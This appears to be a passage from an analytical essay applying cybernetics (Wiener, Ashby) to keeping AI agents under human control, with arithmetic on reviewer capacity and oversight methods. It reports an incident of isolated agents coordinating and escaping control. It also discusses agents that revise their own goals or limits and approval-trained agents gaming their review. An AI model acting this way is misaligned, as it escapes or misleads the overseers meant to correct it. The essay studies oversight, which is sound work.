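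Results on the best team size also differ. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a study of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, in which the gains over a single agent were often minimal. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and that in larger teams coordination took up a growing share of the work. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from small teams that ten agents would need about 157 turns of reasoning, compared with 7 for one.

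*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports the clearest contrary result. Its agents post their findings to a shared store and search it, without a coordinator or direct messages. Each search returns at most a fixed number of posts, ranked by relevance and by how often other agents have cited them. This design outperformed a coordinator-based one using the same amount of computation, and it kept improving as agents were added, up to 128. Limiting what each agent reads keeps its burden from growing with the group, which is also the advantage of limiting the links into each part of a network. Ranking by citations could amplify a popular mistake, but in these tests it was a good guide to quality.

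The comparison weakens any general claim that teams need a central controller. It is consistent with Ashby's use of "coordination", which requires only that the parts affect one another in ways that suit the whole. However, the experiments so far cover only a few kinds of task, and a group that performs well on average may still spread a rare error widely.

### Coordination without control

All these experiments score the agents on a task that the researchers chose, so better coordination counts as better performance. But agents can also coordinate in ways their developer did not intend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated coordinated with one another during an incident in July 2026. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*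 (Forlini, 2026) describes the agents as having escaped their developer's control.

Coordination concerns how the parts of a system affect one another, whereas regulation concerns whether variables that somebody has to choose stay within their limits. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents in a group may temporarily depart from their own goals to serve a shared objective. This flexibility is useful if their developer intended that objective, but it can also help the group pursue one the developer did not intend.

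A developer therefore needs separate evidence for each property. In the design with a shared store, posts remain after the agents that wrote them stop, so the group can carry on when some members fail. This makes the group more reliable while it is doing what its developer wants, but would probably also make it harder to stop if it were doing something else.

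## Cybernetic accounts of keeping AI systems under control, 1960 to 2026

Cyberneticians worried about the difficulty of stopping a machine in time long before AI agents existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, they could beat the people who had written them, using tactics nobody had foreseen.

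Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but they might understand it too late to act, as a driver can see a wall and still hit it before the car stops. Being able to switch the machine off is not enough either if it works through its data faster than anyone can follow, because the operator doesn't know when to use the switch. Wiener compared this operator to the patients who cannot stand, although their muscles are sound, because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are.

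In another of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed to maximise output, and its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and customers buy 6,000. Unsold stock grows by 4,000 bottles a day, reaching 28,000 if the owner finds out after a week and 720,000 if he finds out after 180 days. If production and sales were both ten times as fast, a week's delay would leave 280,000 bottles unsold.

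Faster news would not cure the factory's other fault, which is that its program counts bottles made, whereas the owner wants bottles he can sell. Wiener's warning therefore contains two separate requirements:

- Timely feedback: information about what the machine is doing must reach someone who can change its course before the damage is done.
- The right controlled variable: the quantity that the machine holds steady or increases must be the one people actually care about.

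Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Good feedback gives people time to notice a badly chosen purpose and replace it. But feedback about the wrong quantity doesn't help, and better production figures would only help a bottle factory make more bottles. Wiener's most serious case was a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules at the cost of national survival, and nobody would be left to correct them.

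Theorems support the requirement of timely feedback for simple loops, such as the water bath with a delayed thermometer, but Wiener extended it to thinking machines by analogy. He supported the requirement about purpose with examples and with fairy tales about wishes granted too literally. His only evidence from real learning machines was the checkers programs, which show that a program can outplay its author but not that the author cannot stop it.

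### Control as setting and achieving goals

Most writers on the loss of control over AI mean that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control in terms of people's goals, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and nobody who buys a lottery ticket controls the result, because they can't reliably win. A shepherd with a good dog does control the flock, even without commanding each sheep.

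By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Suppose people flood a court with fake evidence that AI systems produce cheaply and experts can check only at great expense. The court may no longer be able to reach reliable verdicts, even though no AI system controls it.

Chin and colleagues list four things that a person or an organisation needs in order to be in control:

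1. It can set goals, and replace them when they fail or stop serving their purpose.
2. It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
3. It has requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it.
4. The goals of its parts are sufficiently aligned with its own.

Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. If the owner of a 10-kilowatt boiler has capped it at 6 kilowatts to save fuel, the house will get cold on a day when it needs 8. Similarly, a supervisor who has the authority to stop a process but never uses it adds nothing to its regulation. They hold that only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. This agrees with the entropy version of the law, which measures the responses that a regulator actually makes.

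These accounts also consider speed. A thermostat that takes one reading a year cannot regulate a room, however powerful its heater. A company that can answer any single request for information may still miss its legal deadlines if a thousand arrive together. These examples are convincing, but they extend Ashby's law, which, unlike the data-rate theorem for linear systems, does not account for time. The company does not need a theorem to estimate how many days its replies will take, because it can divide the number of requests by the number it can answer in a day.

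AI can both add disturbances and reduce people's capacity to deal with them. To support the second effect, Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which some people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant. After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, these people solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent among people who had never had it. The effect is fairly large, but the trials measured arithmetic just after the loss of a tool, so they don't show how much skill a professional supervisor would lose over several years.

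Most of their other evidence consists of incidents they chose to illustrate the four requirements. These incidents show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often. They also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, which is more than the theorem proves.

Chin and colleagues' most useful claim for oversight is that variety and alignment often conflict. A delivery company can forbid its drivers to leave the planned route, which keeps them working towards its aims, but a driver who meets a closed road then has no permitted way round it. Chin and colleagues accept that there are exceptions, since a part sometimes needs more freedom to serve the whole.

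### Classical laws for AI agents

Wang and colleagues apply cybernetics to the agents themselves. They argue that developers have built today's agents by trial and error, and they propose a framework, Agent Cybernetics, that turns six ideas from earlier cybernetics into design principles. They describe all six as formal results, but some have much stronger support than others.

| Classical idea | Principle for AI agents | Status |
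|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Use the result of each action when choosing the next | Theorems for loops with known equations, analogy for agents |
| Requisite variety | Have enough actions and internal states for the environment | Theorem about tables of outcomes, analogy for agents |
| Homeostasis and ultrastability | Hold the task steady, and revise it if corrections keep failing | Demonstrated in Ashby's homeostat, analogy for agents |
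| Black box | Treat documentation as a hypothesis and test how the environment responds | A method of investigation |
| Second-order cybernetics | Monitor the agent's own reasoning as well as its actions | A general perspective, analogy for agents |
| Channel capacity | Keep only text that helps with the next decision | Theorem about communication, analogy for agents |

Wang and colleagues correctly present the law of requisite variety as a theorem. Their principle for agents, however, requires an agent's actions and internal states each to have at least as much variety as the environment, which is more than most tasks need. A thermostat with two states can regulate a room whose temperature takes countless values, because most differences between those values do not require different actions. An agent needs to distinguish only the situations that require different responses, and Wang and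 colleagues give no method for counting those situations.

The framework is most developed on stability and adaptation. An agent that works through hundreds of steps may drift from its task as error messages and half-finished plans crowd out the original instructions, but holding it rigidly to those instructions will make it fail if they turn out to be wrong. Wang and colleagues propose a fast loop and a slow loop. In programming, the fast loop would restate the original specification every 20 to 50 steps and list the requirements that are still failing. If the same requirements kept failing over several checks, the slow loop would reformulate the goal or refer the matter to a person.

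They derive this design from Ashby's ultrastable system, but the slow loop in Agent Cybernetics may alter the limits, whereas the homeostat's altered only the connections and left the limits on the magnets fixed. A thermostat built on this principle could respond to a room that stayed at 15 °C by changing its limits to make 15 °C acceptable. Ashby's argument that the search ends in an acceptable state therefore doesn't carry over unless something outside the agent decides which revisions are legitimate. Wang and colleagues partly provide for this. A research agent, for example, would need evidence and an explicit confirmation before it could change the question it was studying.

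The paper analyses three kinds of work as evidence. Programming gives an agent clear, immediate feedback because a test passes or fails. Using a computer through its screen gives rich but less definite feedback, and research gives sparse, slow results. The paper describes typical failures in each, such as an agent that receives an error message and then repeats the plan that caused it. Its recommendations are specific enough to test, but it reports no experiments. It ranks the monitoring of an agent's own reasoning as the cheapest and most valuable improvement, but this ranking is a hypothesis until somebody compares agents with and without it.

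### One reviewer and a thousand decisions

The same ideas apply to the people who supervise agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that people struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, and that an emergency stop or a return to an earlier state may come too late if an action is irreversible. In an invented example, a group of agents makes 1,000 decisions an hour, 10 of which would do harm. One reviewer always recognises a harmful decision but can check only 50 decisions an hour, at 72 seconds each.

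A reviewer who checks every decision in order of arrival quickly falls behind. After eight hours the agents have made 8,000 decisions and the reviewer has checked 400. The other 7,600 would take another 152 hours to check, so the reviewer would find the last harmful decisions long after they had taken effect. If the agents have to wait for approval instead, every decision is checked, but they complete only 50 an hour. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that such oversight can remove the main reason for using agents.

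**Sampling.** If the reviewer picks 50 decisions an hour at random, each decision has a 5 per cent chance of selection. On average, the reviewer stops 0.5 harmful decisions an hour and lets 9.5 through. Sampling is much better at revealing a general change. If the share of harmful decisions rises from 1 to 10 per cent, an hour's sample will contain about five of them, with only about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing none. The reviewer is then regulating the error rate rather than the safety of each decision.

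**Grouping.** Suppose the 1,000 decisions fall into 40 groups of 25, and every decision in a group deserves the same verdict. The reviewer can check one from each group, apply the verdict to the rest, and have ten checks left over. But if every group contains one decision that deserves the opposite verdict, the reviewer will usually check a typical case and get the odd one wrong. One time in 25, the reviewer will check the odd one and get the other 24 wrong. Over 40 groups, this averages about 77 wrong verdicts an hour, although only 40 decisions were unusual.

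**Limiting permitted actions.** A designer could let the agents act freely only where a person can easily undo the result. If 960 decisions an hour are of this kind, the reviewer can approve the remaining 40 in advance and have ten checks left over. Those 40 decisions have to wait for approval, and the designer must correctly judge which actions are reversible. If 1 per cent of the supposedly reversible decisions cannot be undone, the agents will make about ten of these an hour, and the reviewer will find roughly one every ten hours using the spare checks.

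This arithmetic does not depend on Ashby's theorem, which concerns the variety of decisions rather than their number, so a thousand identical decisions need only one response. But the theorem does explain why the methods differ. Grouping works when one response suits many cases, while limits on the agents reduce the variety that the reviewer has to match. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which proposes a control architecture for companies, reports a similar conclusion from practitioners: human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents, so machines should absorb the variety while people set the boundaries and remain responsible for the consequences.

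The timing of checks matters as well as their number. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law of requisite variety to argue that a single audit cannot be the only oversight of a fleet of agents that choose their own paths, because the audit happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. It correctly describes this as an application of the law, not a proof. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that agents may need review after the event, intervention while they act, and continuous monitoring of the whole system. It also proposes that when one action is waiting for approval, the agent should continue with any work that doesn't depend on it. In a 20-step plan where three steps depend on the one that is waiting, the other 16 can go ahead.

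A real reviewer would also miss some harmful decisions. One who recognised only 80 per cent of those they saw would stop 0.4 an hour by random sampling. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring what oversight achieves: how many problems people detect, how well and how quickly they intervene, how heavy their workload is, and whether the system recovers. The presence of an approval button is not evidence of any of this. There is also no established limit on how many agents one person can supervise. Without such measurements, the reviewer in the example could be held responsible for 9.5 harmful decisions an hour that nobody had shown them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* borrows the term "liability sponge" for this role.

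### Stability and alignment

All these methods keep a system near a target, but they do not establish that the target is a good one. A stable system keeps its variables within limits, but it is aligned only if those variables and limits are the ones that people want. A group of agents can coordinate well in pursuit of something its developer never intended, as happened in the incident of July 2026.

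Stability can even make a bad target harder to correct. If a thermostat is wrongly set to 30 °C and someone opens a window to cool the room, the thermostat turns up the heat to counter the disturbance from the cold air. If it also keeps a running total of its errors and its heater is powerful enough, it will cancel the window's effect completely. The person has to change the setting itself, which is why the first of Chin and colleagues' requirements includes the ability to replace a goal.

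Both 2026 accounts acknowledge this limit. Chin and colleagues write that control implies nothing about how good the goals are, so a well-run criminal gang could meet their definition. They require a system's smaller goals to serve its larger ones, but this doesn't determine what the larger goals should be. Wang and colleagues call their contribution to alignment architectural and do not offer a theory of values. They suggest that developers would gain more from improving the model that predicts human preferences during training than from enlarging the agent. This is plausible, but they don't measure either gain.

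Stability is still worth having, because people who have chosen a good target need a system that can hold it. Wiener's other requirement concerns whether the target is good, which theorems about feedback do not establish.

### Counting, learning and watching the watchers

Requisite variety is also hard to apply because nobody can list everything that might happen to an agent on the open web. Chin and colleagues admit that a designer may not know the necessary variety in advance, and that it changes as norms and knowledge change. An incomplete count can still show that a regulator is inadequate. If an engineer finds 60 situations that each need a different response, a regulator with only 50 responses is inadequate whatever else the environment contains. If the regulator has 70, the engineer still cannot tell whether that is enough, because there may be situations that nobody has thought of.

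Agents that learn from their reviewers do not fit Ashby's game, in which the disturbance comes first and does not depend on how the regulator responded last time. If developers retrain the agents on decisions that reviewers approved, those approvals shape the next decisions, much as a bank's forecasts shape its later data. Such training tends to raise the approval rate whether or not the decisions improve. If approvals rise from 90 to 98 per cent while customers complain as often as before, the review has become a worse measure of quality. In principle, the remedy is to treat the reviewers and agents as one system and judge it by results that neither the reviewers nor the training program used, such as the complaints.

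Wiener suspected a deeper conflict between intelligence and obedience. Slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This is an analogy, and he gave no proof that it holds for machines. Chin and colleagues' trade-off between variety and alignment is a milder version, in which constraints have drawbacks but may be worth it.

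Their paper adds that an attempt to restore control can itself become a disturbance. In a hypothetical scenario, a government finds that an AI system monitoring its border makes too many errors, so it sends troops there until engineers repair the system. The neighbouring state mistakes the deployment for aggression, and an easily repaired fault leads to a conflict that is hard to resolve. The overcorrecting ship and the water bath with too much gain failed in a similar way. The theory of those loops cannot predict how a government will behave, but it suggests considering how large and how late a correction will be before making it.

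Whoever regulates the agents may need regulating too. *The CASE Framework* asks who governs the governor, a question that seems to lead to an endless series of supervisors. The total work can still be limited. If the reviewer checks 50 of the 1,000 decisions each hour, a second person checks one in 20 of those reviews, and a third checks one in 20 of the second person's, the total is 50 + 2.5 + 0.125 and so on, which never reaches 53 checks an hour. However, coverage shrinks just as fast, and extra levels add little if everyone in the chain shares the same mistaken idea of what counts as harm.

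A supervisor can also be much simpler than what it supervises. Wang and colleagues note that a program could detect an agent stuck in a loop by counting repeated actions in its log, without understanding the agent's reasoning. This works for faults with a recognisable pattern but not for badly chosen goals, so the chain of supervision has to end with people who set the goals and are willing to reconsider them.

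Wiener observed that two controllers on very different time scales will have trouble working together, whichever is slower. If a legislature takes three years to revise a rule and developers replace their agents every three months, the agents that prompted the revision will be twelve versions out of date by the time it arrives.
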